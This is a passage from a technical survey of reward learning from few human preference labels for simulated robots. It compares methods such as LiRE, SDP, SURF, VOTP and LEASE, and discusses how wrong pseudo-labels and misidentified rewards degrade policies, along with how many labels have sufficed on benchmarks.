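On Dial Turn, the linear rule could account for nearly all of the improvement. On Box Close and Lever Pull, combining the two changes improved results more than the changes did separately. With 500 labels, LiRE did better than separate pairs with the exponential rule on all of the eight tasks except Sweep, though the two were nearly tied on Drawer Open.

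By default, LiRE starts a new list after every 100 answers, because placing a new segment in a longer list takes more comparisons. Longer lists still gave better results in the two tasks Choi and colleagues tested. Putting all 500 answers into one list raised success from 67 to 78 percent on a button-pressing task and from 96 to 99 percent on Lever Pull. They also compared LiRE with SeqRank, a 2023 method that compares each new segment with an earlier one and builds much shorter rankings. SeqRank produced about 2.2 pairs per answer and LiRE about 11. With the linear rule and 500 labels, average success was 62 percent for SeqRank and 75 percent for LiRE.

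LiRE's advantage in pairs disappears with very few labels. In the worst case, ten answers can order only five segments, which gives ten pairs, no more than the number of labels. Yet when Luu and colleagues ran LiRE with ten labels, it averaged 64.0 percent on manipulation, close to VOTP's 67.6 percent. The number of pairs is unlikely to explain this result, but the linear rule may explain part of it. Luu and colleagues also adopted that rule for VOTP's reward model on Meta-World.

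#### When the order is wrong

LiRE assumes that preferences are transitive, so that they form one consistent order. A scripted teacher satisfies this except when it reports ties. It may label A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, even though A and C differ enough for it to prefer one. Human preferences can also form cycles, for instance if someone judges one comparison by speed and another by safety.

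One wrong answer can also produce several wrong labels. Suppose a tenth segment is better than the other nine, but the teacher wrongly says it is worse than the middle one. Even if all later answers are correct, the search places it just below the middle, so it ranks below five segments it should beat. That makes five of the 45 labels wrong, while the same mistake in a set of 25 separate pairs would affect only one label.

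Even so, LiRE's performance fell less than that of separate pairs when Choi and colleagues randomly flipped up to 30 percent of the answers. The correct pairs around a misplaced segment may limit the damage. Ties reduced LiRE's lead over separate pairs much more than flipped answers did. The lead shrank when the scripted teacher called more pairs equal, and on one task it disappeared.

Each question also depends on the previous answer, so several people can't work on the same list at once. With many labelers, separate pairs may take less time even if they require more labels.

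### Starting from behavior that is known to be bad

LiRE gets more out of the teacher's answers, but a new reward model still starts with random rewards for everything. A person might use the first few answers to explain that flailing on the ground is bad, which the researchers already know. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used this knowledge in a method called SDP, or Sub-optimal Data Pre-training:

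1. Record 50,000 steps of a robot taking random actions.
2. Label every step with the lowest reward in the environment, usually zero.
3. Train the reward model to predict these values by minimizing the squared error.
4. Put the same steps in the replay buffer, and let the policy train and act for a while to produce new behavior.
5. Begin the usual feedback sessions, drawing clips only from the new behavior.

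These pseudo-labels are rewards for single steps, not preferences between segments, so they set a minimum reward. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot do this because it depends only on differences in reward. The pseudo-labels also cover much more behavior than a small set of preference labels can.

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four online methods (PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net) on nine tasks, with a scripted teacher and five runs each. SDP significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task. The original methods also received the random data, so having more data doesn't explain the difference. On Walker-walk with 100 labels, SDP raised PEBBLE's final return from 174 to 490 and SURF's from 202 to 436, so it can help even a method that already uses pseudo-labels, as SURF does.

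The average final result fell in three combinations, though not significantly. Two of the reported significance tests, both for Door Unlock, don't match the scores given with them. An increase from 20 to 80 percent for SURF is reported as insignificant, while one from 26 to 36 percent for RUNE is reported as significant. These errors offset each other, so the total of 23 is probably about right.

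#### When bad data is good enough

SDP can help even when some of its zero labels are wrong. The labels were nearly exact on Cheetah-run, where random actions never earned more than 0.007 per step. On Quadruped-walk, some random steps earned almost the maximum reward of 1, but SDP still raised PEBBLE's final return from 350 to 753. The teacher's later answers can correct the reward model, which then re-scores the replay buffer and replaces the initial zeros. Performance dropped when Muslimani and Taylor kept the zeros fixed in the buffer.

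The data also has to come from the robot. Pretraining the reward model on recorded states and actions worked better than pretraining it on random numbers or setting all the network's weights to zero. The model apparently needs to learn what bad behavior looks like, not just start with low outputs.

Data from another task can also help. In three tests, Muslimani and Taylor used data from partly trained policies that scored about 15 to 20 percent as high as fully trained ones. In one, data from a walker learning to stand helped it learn to walk about as much as random data from the walking task did.

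SDP failed when the data came from a fully trained policy, because it taught the reward model that good behavior was worthless. A collection of old robot recordings may contain some successes, so someone would have to check it before labeling everything as bad. SDP also can't help to choose between two good attempts, which still requires the teacher. (Muslimani and Taylor also tested it with human teachers.)

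### Treating unlabeled behavior as good

In *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023) assumed almost the opposite, that the teacher would prefer any behavior they had not yet judged. Their method adds two losses to PEBBLE.

The triplet loss compares the rewards predicted at each step of an unlabeled segment with those of the winner and the loser of a labeled pair. It pushes the unlabeled segment's rewards closer to the winner's and farther from the loser's, and reaches zero once they are closer to the winner's by more than a set margin. It uses the predicted rewards directly, whereas SURF's pseudo-labels reduce them to a choice between two segments.

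Treating all unlabeled behavior as good is wrong early in training, when most of the buffer consists of failures. The assumption becomes more plausible later, because an improving policy produces behavior that the teacher would prefer to many of the segments it rejected earlier. This may be why the loss helped.

Comparing rewards step by step creates another problem, because two segments can have the same total reward but differ at every step. Over four steps, for example, rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 both add up to 2. The triplet loss can therefore treat two equally good walkers as different if their strides are out of phase, although the Bradley-Terry model would rate them equally.

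The action-distance loss uses the time between states instead of preferences. It takes two states from the same recording and trains the reward model so that the squared distance between its internal vectors for those states equals the number of steps from one to the other. The algorithm uses only recent recordings because the number of steps depends on how the current policy moves.

Like REED's next-state prediction, this loss helps the reward model learn about movement without labels. But a robot with a regular gait returns to nearly the same posture after every stride. If a stride takes 25 timesteps, the loss pushes two nearly identical states toward a squared distance of 25. It also places a state just before a collision close to the collision, even though their rewards should differ greatly.

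Verma and colleagues tested the two losses on Quadruped-walk with 1,000 labels and Sweep Into with 10,000. On Quadruped-walk, PEBBLE reached a return of about 400, while their method matched the return of 980 achieved by a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. On Sweep Into, their method succeeded almost 100 percent of the time. Each loss alone improved on PEBBLE, and combining them worked best.

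This is weaker evidence than SDP's 36 comparisons because Verma and colleagues used two tasks, did not state the number of runs, and compared their results with SURF's published scores instead of running SURF themselves. The success of the triplet loss therefore doesn't show that unlabeled behavior is usually good. Replacing the unlabeled segments with random ones from the start of training would test how much that assumption matters.

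### Creating new clips

The methods so far label behavior that the robot has recorded. *SEQUEL* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2024) instead creates new pairs from existing ones. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a segment into a short vector and can reconstruct the segment from it. Interpolating between the vectors of two segments gives a new vector, which the network can turn into a segment the robot never recorded.

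This resembles the mixing of labeled pairs, but it blends compressed descriptions instead of joint angles and positions. If the network has learned which movements are possible, a blend of two walking clips is more likely to look like walking. SEQUEL keeps the new pairs close to those that people labeled. It also avoids pairs on which the reward model's predictions are too uncertain, so it still relies partly on the model's confidence.

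The method assumes that small changes in the compressed vector do not reverse the preference. As with cropping, this assumption is risky when one moment decides the outcome. Marta and colleagues found that the additional pairs improved the reward model's predictions on new behavior without more human answers. They also tested SEQUEL with human users in a simulation of a robot moving among people.

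Flow-to-Better (FTB; Zhang et al., 2024) generates whole trajectories that should be preferable to the recorded ones. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data through many small corrections. The generated trajectories could help when a dataset contains few good attempts, but only if they are better than the originals and physically possible for the robot.

Luu and colleagues tested FTB with ten labels on the same datasets as VOTP. It averaged 85.4 on locomotion, compared with VOTP's 92.8, and had the highest score of any method on one hopping dataset. On manipulation, it averaged 48.6 percent, below the 51.4 percent that the standard policy-learning algorithm reached with every reward set to zero. Luu and colleagues used FTB's default settings but tuned several rival methods, so the comparison may understate how well FTB can perform. They did not tune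 FTB because one run took about two days, compared with less than two hours for VOTP.

Vision-language models can also label pairs directly, although Luu and colleagues noted that this works well only with carefully written prompts.

### What each source trusts

| Method | What it trusts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| SURF | The reward model's confident predictions | The model is confident and wrong |
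| VOTP | Clips that look alike deserve similar preferences | The important difference is invisible to the video network |
| LiRE | The teacher's preferences form a consistent order | A wrong answer puts a segment in the wrong part of the list |
| SDP | The starting data is almost all bad | The data contains good behavior |
| Verma and colleagues' triplet loss | The teacher would prefer behavior not yet judged | The buffer contains mostly failures |
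| SEQUEL | Segments with similar compressed vectors keep the same preference | A small change turns success into failure |
| FTB | Generated trajectories are better and physically possible | The robot cannot reproduce them, or they are no better |

The right choice depends partly on what someone can easily check. Someone can tell whether SDP's assumption holds by watching random behavior for a few minutes, but checking VOTP's pseudo-labels uses up some of the very few labels available.

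The methods also differ in how easily the teacher can correct the reward model. SDP applies its pseudo-labels before the first feedback session, so every later answer can change the reward model. In VOTP, ten teacher labels have to offset any errors in up to 50,000 pseudo-labels, which stay fixed throughout training. Errors in the reward model therefore cannot make the pseudo-labels worse, as they can in SURF, but improvements in the reward model cannot correct them either.

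## How wrong pseudo-labels reach the policy

Confirmation bias is a model's tendency to reinforce its mistakes when it trains on its own pseudo-labels. In online learning, the reward model's mistakes can also grow because the learned reward determines which behavior the robot tries next.

### How a mistake grows online

Suppose the teacher's first answers for a walker mostly favor clips of walking over clips of standing still. The walking figure leans forward, so the reward model learns to reward leaning. In SURF, the mistake can then grow as follows:

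1. None of the labeled clips shows a steep forward lunge, so no label corrects the high reward that the model gives to lunging.
2. The model compares a lunge with an upright walk from the buffer, gives the lunge a probability above 0.99 and labels it as better.
3. Training on this pseudo-label widens the gap between the two predicted rewards, so more pairs like it pass the threshold.
4. The algorithm re-scores the buffer with the updated model, and the policy learns to lunge.
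5. The robot's new recordings fill the buffer with lunges.
6. The next pool of unlabeled pairs comes from this buffer, so the model labels many more lunges as winners.

The buffer's contents can change quickly. If the buffer holds 60,000 steps when the walker starts lunging, lunges make up a quarter of it after another 20,000 steps. About 38 percent of randomly drawn pairs then compare a lunge with older behavior. After 20,000 more steps, that share rises to 48 percent.

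SURF asks the teacher to label the pairs on which its three reward networks disagree most, which makes a mistake they share harder to catch. If they all overrate lunging, the teacher may rarely see a lunge next to a walk.

Self-training is less dangerous on a fixed dataset than on a robot. He et al. point out that a model trained on all of its own pseudo-labels would perform the same as before. But a robot keeps adding new behavior, so its reward model can do more damage over time even if the model's rankings never change.

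The model can also miss something important without assigning a wrong label, as with the near-ties in the similarity trap. Kang and colleagues say that in semi-supervised learning "the rich get richer", because it mostly helps with pairs the model already tells apart.

### Which links disappear offline

In offline training the dataset is fixed, so a behavior that the reward model overrates cannot become more common in the data or change which pairs receive pseudo-labels. The model can still label pairs wrongly, train on those labels and pass the error to the policy. Luu and colleagues suggested this confirmation bias as the likely reason that SURF did worse on their hopping datasets than training on ten labels alone.

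Many offline algorithms also keep the policy close to the recorded behavior, which limits how far it can follow a bad reward. Luu and colleagues tested an extreme case by reversing the sign of the true reward. On Door Open, the policy still succeeded 39 percent of the time, against 60 percent with zero reward and 79 percent with the true reward. But on a hopping dataset recorded during training, the score fell from 87.5 with the true reward to 0.6 with the reversed one. That dataset probably contains many failed attempts for the policy to copy.

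In some offline methods, the policy influences which pairs get pseudo-labels, as it does online. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to predict the robot's next state and lets the current policy act in this learned simulation. The reward model labels pairs of the resulting clips and retrains on them while the policy is still learning.

### How many labels are wrong

Let $e_L$ be the error rate of the teacher's labels, $e_U$ the error rate of the accepted pseudo-labels, and $a$ the share of unlabeled pairs that pass the threshold. SURF draws four unlabeled pairs for each labeled one, so each teacher label comes with an average of $4a$ pseudo-labels. The error rate of the mixed training data is

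$$e_{\text{mix}}=\frac{e_L+4a\,e_U}{1+4a}.$$

With $e_L=0.10$, $e_U=0.15$ and $a=0.5$, 13 percent of the training labels are wrong. For every 100 teacher labels, of which 10 are wrong, there are 200 pseudo-labels, of which 30 are wrong. Pseudo-labels therefore make up two thirds of the terms in the loss, and 10 percent of the training labels would be wrong even if the teacher made no mistakes. Pseudo-labels can also lower the average error rate if they are more accurate than the teacher, which is possible because they tend to cover easier pairs.

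The average understates the harm when the mistakes are related, and they are likely to be, because the same reward model produced them all. If the 30 wrong pseudo-labels were scattered over many kinds of behavior, correct labels would outnumber them everywhere and the model could average them out. But suppose all 30 rank a lunge above a walk, and only five teacher labels rank the walk higher. The model fits these 35 labels best by giving the lunge a probability of 30/35, or 0.86, of being preferred. The policy then learns to lunge, even though the overall error rate is still 13 percent.

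More data reduces the effect of random errors in pseudo-labels, but not of errors that many labels share. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound for language models trained on pseudo-labeled preferences. One term in the bound measures the mismatch between pseudo-labels and true preferences, and it need not shrink as the number of samples grows.

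The formula counts labels without weighting them by how strongly each one affects training, so it may overstate the influence of SURF's pseudo-labels, whose gradients are often small. It is a better guide for methods that train a new network on a fixed set of pseudo-labels.

### Why accurate predictions can produce a bad policy

A policy can learn the wrong behavior from a reward model that ranks almost every test pair correctly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated tasks on 52,326 error-free comparisons each. They used no pseudo-labels, so their results show what can go wrong even with plenty of correct labels.

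| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it. Faster movement went with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The policy then spun the arm much faster than in the training clips, and at those speeds the bonus became large. Under the learned reward, this policy had a return of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for a policy that reached the target. In the feeding task, most training clips showed the spoon approaching from the front, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the person's head.

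Mistakes in the labels made the policies worse even though the reward models' accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy produced worse policies than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5 percent.

#### From reward error to regret

Regret is the true return that the robot loses by following the learned reward instead of the true one. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ the return that the reward model predicts. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned reward, then $\hat J(\pi^*)\le\hat J(\hat\pi)$, and so

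$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which the model underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the learned one. If the predicted reward is never off by more than 0.05 per step, the regret over 1,000 steps is at most 100. But the error has to be that small in every state either policy visits, and labeled pairs from earlier behavior may not cover those states.

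Liu and colleagues prove a related result for offline learning. It compares the learned policy with the policy $\mu$ that recorded the dataset, not with the best possible policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\mu)-J(\hat\pi)\le\xi+\frac{1+C(\hat\pi)}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{4c}{NL^2}\log\frac{\mathcal N(1/N)}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\frac{4R_{\max}^2\log(1/\delta)}{NL}}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of labeled pairs, $L$ the segment length, $\gamma$ the discount on future rewards, $c$ a constant, and $\xi$ the loss due to the offline algorithm itself. $\mathcal N$ measures how many different reward functions the model can represent. The theorem assumes that one of these functions is close to the true reward and that no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size.

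The coefficient $C(\hat\pi)$ is the average reward error on the learned policy's behavior divided by the average error on the recorded behavior, ignoring the sign. It can be huge if the policy moves to states that the model badly overrates, as the spinning arm did, and the guarantee is then weak. It can also be huge because positive and negative errors cancel out in the recorded data. Calculating $C(\hat\pi)$ requires knowing the true reward.

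This bound omits wrong pseudo-labels, which Liu and colleagues cover in a separate theorem. That theorem adds $\eta\Omega$ to a bound on the reward model's expected loss, where $\eta$ is the pseudo-labels' error rate and $\Omega$ is the largest possible loss on a pair. With PEBBLE's rewards between −1 and 1 and 50-step segments, $\Omega$ is about 100. If 10 percent of pseudo-labels are wrong, the extra term is 10, while a model that always predicts a tie has a loss of 0.69. The theorem therefore shows that wrong pseudo-labels matter, but it is too loose to predict how much they raise the loss.

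### Ways to break the chain

#### New answers and updated pseudo-labels

The most direct remedy is to show the teacher the new behavior. A comparison between spinning and reaching would have exposed the error in Tien and colleagues' reward model. They suggested that collecting labels repeatedly during training may prevent some of these failures, which is consistent with Christiano and colleagues' earlier results. In SURF, reserving a few questions for random pairs of new and old clips would help catch mistakes that all three networks share.

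Predicting the pseudo-labels again at every gradient step, as SURF does, can help the teacher's new answers correct wrong pseudo-labels. Suppose 100 pseudo-labels rank a lunge above a walk, the teacher contradicts them twice, and each label has equal weight. If the pseudo-labels are fixed, the model fits the data best when it gives the lunge a probability of 100/102, or 0.98, of being preferred. If the algorithm predicts them again and keeps only those with a probability above 0.99, it drops all 100, and only the teacher's two answers remain. With a threshold of 0.95, the teacher would have to contradict the pseudo-labels six times before the algorithm dropped them. Park and colleagues did not compare fixed and updated pseudo-labels in their main experiments, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

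A similar idea has worked on a real robot that learns from corrections to its actions. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) uses later versions of a policy to choose new actions for old recordings, and accepts a new action only if several versions agree on it. Since all versions can share a mistake, the method trains the policy toward a range of actions around the new one instead of that exact action. On a tomato-picking task, success rose from 40 to 80 percent with the same human feedback. In simulation, the method also beat copying the new actions exactly.

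#### Stricter filters

LEASE accepts a pseudo-label only if the average prediction of three reward networks is confident and their individual predictions are similar. Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of its pseudo-labels on three tasks with a simulated hand, using 100 teacher labels. Accuracy was 85.4 percent without a filter and 87.4 percent with both checks. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives different improvements.) With only the confidence check, accuracy was 86.0 percent, even though the confidence threshold was 0.95.

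On two locomotion datasets with human labels, training on unfiltered pseudo-labels produced less accurate reward predictions than training on the 100 labels alone, but the policies did not always get worse. The table shows average scores over three runs with two offline algorithms, CQL and IQL.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Labels only | All pseudo-labels | Filtered pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
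| Hopper, medium-expert | CQL | 53.6 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | CQL | 48.3 | 49.9 | 53.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | IQL | 56.0 | 53.9 | 55.9 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | IQL | 59.1 | 54.5 | 60.2 |

Filtering beat using every pseudo-label in all four cases, but it clearly improved on labels alone only with CQL.

#### Starting over

PerSPL starts each round with a randomly initialized network, but bad pseudo-labels can still do harm. Xu and colleagues found that without the penalty on average scores, unlabeled data reduced accuracy for users in the training set by up to 6.5 points.

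#### Held-out labels

Labels kept out of training can reveal mistakes only if they cover the behavior the policy now produces. Tien and colleagues' test pairs came from the same kind of data as their training pairs, so they did not reveal the mistake behind the spinning arm.

A more useful test would pair recent clips with older ones. Suppose the teacher checks 20 such pairs, chosen at random from those on which the model is at least 99 percent confident. If that confidence were justified, the teacher would find two or more mistakes less than 2 percent of the time. Twenty answers can therefore reveal a serious failure, though they cannot prove that the pseudo-labels are accurate.

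#### Lower rewards for unfamiliar behavior

An offline algorithm can also estimate rewards pessimistically for behavior that the data covers poorly. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an estimated lower bound on the reward as the pseudo-label, so its pseudo-labels are rewards instead of preferences. In a small grid task, this clearly beat ordinary pseudo-labels when the dataset covered the grid poorly, and the advantage shrank as coverage improved. In online learning, the same pessimism could discourage a robot from trying unfamiliar behavior, which it needs to do to explore.

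#### Measuring accuracy during training

The accuracy figures for LEASE and VOTP are single measurements from offline experiments. No robot study appears to have tracked pseudo-label accuracy throughout an online run, so the full feedback chain is plausible but has not been measured directly. In a simulator, the scripted teacher could check every accepted pseudo-label without using the label budget. Counting how many mistakes involve the newest behavior would show whether the policy is making the pseudo-labels worse.

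## How few labels have been enough

A label budget usually counts as enough if the resulting policy does as well as one trained directly on the ground-truth reward. By that standard, the smallest successful budgets range from ten labels to several thousand. Better methods explain part of this range, but much of it comes from the task, the data and how easy it is to score well on the benchmark. Unless stated otherwise, the labels in this section come from error-free scripted teachers.

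### SURF's original results

In Park and colleagues' experiments on Window Open, averaged over five runs, SURF with 400 labels performed as well as SAC trained on the ground-truth reward, while PEBBLE with the same number of labels performed much worse. In Lee and colleagues' earlier experiments, PEBBLE had matched SAC with 2,500 labels.

The sixfold reduction in labels is a rough figure. Lee and colleagues did not test PEBBLE with fewer than 2,500 labels on any manipulation task, so it might have needed fewer. Park and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of labels that SURF needs on Window Open either.

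SURF beat PEBBLE on all six manipulation tasks tested, with budgets of 400 to 10,000 labels, and matched SAC on four of them. It also clearly improved on PEBBLE in three locomotion tasks, with 100 or 1,000 labels.

The SURF paper compared SURF with PEBBLE on Walker-walk using 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels. SURF did better at every budget, with the largest gains at 50 and 100. Metcalf and colleagues later found the same pattern on this task, with SURF's lead shrinking from 0.26 with 50 labels to 0.04 with 500, where 1 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward.

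### SURF in other people's experiments

Later comparisons have been less favorable. In *STAR*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the largest drop, after running PEBBLE and SURF on six tasks, five times each. The table shows their results beside two earlier ones. Scores are relative to training on the true reward, except Muslimani and Taylor's, which are returns out of 1,000.

| Study | Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF |
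|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Muslimani and Taylor | Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 202 |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Bai and colleagues | Three locomotion tasks | 100 to 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Three manipulation tasks | 100 to 4,000 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Bai and colleagues used only 100 labels for Window Open, a quarter as many as Park and colleagues, so their result doesn't contradict the original one. They also used the same network architecture, learning rate and batch size for every method, which may have put SURF at a disadvantage. Still, SURF is meant to help when labels are scarce, and here it did worse on average than the algorithm it extends.

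In its developers' tests, STAR scored 0.88 on locomotion and 1.00 on manipulation without any pseudo-labels. It makes two changes to PEBBLE. The first softens the teacher's labels, for example from 0 and 1 to 0.01 and 0.99. The loss is then lowest when the preferred segment's total reward exceeds the other's by $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, and rises if the gap grows larger. The second change keeps the policy close to actions whose value it can estimate from stored experience.

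A gap of 4.6 is also the minimum for a pair to pass SURF's threshold of 0.99. SURF trains the model to widen gaps beyond that point, while STAR with this setting trains it to narrow them. Tasks with few labels did best with more softening, which suggests that overconfidence is part of the problem when labels are scarce.

On Window Open with 100 labels, STAR succeeded in 65 percent of episodes. Success fell to 50 percent without the softened labels, 41 percent without the constraint on the policy, and 10 percent without either. Training with few labels can therefore fail because of how the policy learns, even if the reward model learns all it can from the labels. A relative score of 1.00 also does not mean that the robot has mastered every task, since the full STAR method still failed in 35 percent of episodes here.

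### Ten labels on recorded data

Luu and colleagues tested much smaller budgets in 2026. They gave each method ten labeled pairs from a fixed dataset and averaged the results of five runs. SURF and their own method, VOTP, could also use unlabeled pairs. VOTP labels clips by their visual similarity to labeled ones. LiRE, which arranges clips in ranked lists, used only the teacher's answers.

The table gives normalized scores for locomotion and success rates in percent for manipulation. "Medium-replay" datasets contain everything a partly trained policy did while learning, and "medium-expert" datasets mix a partly trained policy's behavior with an expert's.

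| Dataset | Zero reward | Ten labels only | SURF | LiRE | VOTP | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 28.0 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 52.1 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 89.1 | 65.5 | 106.3 | 105.7 | 104.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.4 | 32.4 | 64.9 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 72.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100.7 | 103.4 | 103.2 | 109.7 | 108.1 | 109.9 |
| **Locomotion average** | 50.4 | 65.3 | 60.7 | 84.9 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
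| Door Open | 59.6 | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| Drawer Open | 61.0 | 36.0 | 57.6 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 83.2 |
| Plate Slide | 38.4 | 15.2 | 23.2 | 38.0 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Sweep Into | 46.6 | 36.0 | 40.8 | 64.0 | 57.6 | 65.6 |
| **Manipulation average** | 51.4 | 31.0 | 49.0 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 71.0 |

(The paper prints averages of 59.5 and 51.0 for SURF and 83.2 for LiRE on locomotion. These don't match its scores for the individual datasets, so the table uses recalculated averages.)

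SURF beat training on the ten labels alone in all four manipulation tasks. On locomotion, it doubled the score on one walker dataset, made no difference on the other, and did much worse on both hopper datasets. Luu and colleagues blamed confirmation bias.

The steepest fall was on hopper medium-replay, the only dataset in the table with human labels, so SURF faced both a small budget and a less consistent teacher there. The fall from 89.1 to 65.5 on hopper medium-expert happened with scripted labels, so human inconsistency can't be the whole explanation. That second fall is less certain, however, because the standard deviation between runs was 17 to 18 points for both methods.

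VOTP came within two points of the true reward, or exceeded it, on five of the eight datasets. LiRE did the same on a different set of five, without using any unlabeled pairs. Ten labels can therefore be enough on some datasets even without pseudo-labels. VOTP's advantage was largest on hopper medium-replay and Plate Slide, where LiRE fell well short.

#### From 5 to 1,000 labels

Luu and colleagues also varied the number of labels between 5 and 1,000, depending on the task. Without pseudo-labels, the reward model needed roughly 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward on locomotion tasks, and about 1,000 on manipulation tasks. VOTP reached that level with fewer labels than SURF or training on labels alone, except on walker medium-replay.

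These curves show that 500 labels, a common budget for these datasets, are enough for locomotion without a semi-supervised method. A locomotion experiment with that many labels therefore can't reveal much about such a method. Manipulation leaves more room for improvement.

### When almost any reward will do

SURF raised average success on the manipulation tasks from 31 to 49 percent, but the same policy-learning algorithm reached 51 percent with no reward information. SURF beat this zero-reward baseline only on Door Open. On the other three tasks, its pseudo-labels recovered part of the success lost to a poor reward model.

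Ten labels can do worse than none because a reward model with a wrong ranking makes the algorithm favor worse actions. The algorithm copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that seem to lead to higher reward. If every reward is zero, it copies them all equally. Plain imitation of the data indeed gave nearly the same average success as zero rewards, 52 percent.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that offline algorithms often produce good policies even when the rewards are all zero or negated. These algorithms are pessimistic about behavior that the data doesn't cover, so they learn to stay within the recorded behavior over the long run. If most recordings show a robot staying upright, the policy will keep it upright too, whatever the reward model has learned.

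On Walker medium-expert, training with zero reward scored 100.7 and training with the true reward scored 109.9. Every reward-learning method in the table had to score within that narrow range unless it did harm, so we can learn almost nothing about the labels from a high score such as 103 on this dataset.

The replay datasets are more informative, since zero reward scored at least 50 points below the true reward on both. Even so, random rewards between 0 and 1 scored 48.2 on the hopper and 47.3 on the walker, higher than models trained on ten labels alone. This is probably because these episodes end when the robot falls. When every step earns a positive reward, longer episodes earn more, so even random rewards favor staying upright.

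A learned reward doesn't necessarily do this, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine its overall level. If most of the learned rewards are negative, falling early can give a higher total reward than continuing. This could explain some of the very low hopper scores, although Luu and colleagues did not test it. The problem doesn't arise in the online locomotion tasks, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps.

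### One hundred labels against two thousand

Experiments with LEASE, which generates new clips in a learned simulation and filters their pseudo-labels, directly test how many real labels pseudo-labels can replace. Liu and colleagues compared results from 100 labels, with and without LEASE, with those from 2,000 labels in an earlier paper. They used crowdsourced human labels for six locomotion datasets and scripted labels for six datasets from three tasks with a simulated hand. The table gives average normalized scores over three runs with two offline algorithms, CQL and IQL.

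| Datasets | Algorithm | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Locomotion | IQL | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |
| Simulated hand | CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Simulated hand | IQL | 67.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

About 70 percent of the improvement in the first row, where pseudo-labels seem to replace 1,900 real labels, comes from one dataset, walker medium-expert. Its score rose from 77.7 to 98.6, with a standard deviation of 18.1 across the three runs. On three other datasets in that row, 100 real labels alone did as well as 2,000, so the additional 1,900 were unnecessary even without pseudo-labels.

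Pseudo-labels helped little on the datasets where more labels mattered most. On hopper medium-expert, IQL scored 94.3 with 2,000 labels. With 100 labels, it scored about 56 both with and without LEASE. On half-cheetah medium-expert, it scored 91.0 with 2,000 labels, 59.1 with 100, and 60.2 with 100 plus LEASE. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the narrow range of behavior in these datasets, which also limits the variety of the generated clips.

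### Why there is no single minimum

The next table lists label budgets at which a method matched or beat the true reward. Smaller budgets might also have worked, since most studies tried only a few.

| Labels | Method | Task | Setting | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | VOTP, LiRE | Door Open | Offline | 5 |
| 50 to 100 | Labels only | Hopper and walker datasets | Offline | 5 |
| 100 | LiRE | Button Press with a wall | Offline | 6 |
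| 400 | SURF | Window Open | Online | 5 |
| 500 | REED | Quadruped-walk | Online | 10 |
| About 1,000 | Labels only | Meta-World datasets | Offline | 5 |
| 1,400 | PEBBLE | Three locomotion tasks | Online | 10 |
| 2,500 | PEBBLE | Window Open | Online | 10 |

REED, which learns to predict the robot's next state, did better on Quadruped-walk with 50 labels than PEBBLE did with 500, though this wasn't true on every task.

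#### The task

The number of labels a reward model needs can differ greatly between similar tasks. When Choi and colleagues trained a standard reward model on 500 labels, the resulting policy opened a drawer in 98 percent of attempts but pressed a button behind a wall in only 0.1 percent. Both figures are averages of six runs on datasets of the same kind.

More labels of the same type didn't solve the harder tasks. Doubling the number of labels from 500 to 1,000 raised the standard model's average success on eight tasks only from 40 to 44 percent, compared with 86 percent for the true reward. On three of the tasks, its success stayed below 50 percent even with 2,000 labels. LiRE improved from 75 to 83 percent when its labels doubled from 500 to 1,000, so the standard model was limited by what it learned from each label as well as by the number of labels.

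On the button-pressing task with the wall, training with the true reward succeeded only 56 percent of the time, so a method can match it without reliably pressing the button. This makes LiRE's result there with 100 labels less impressive.

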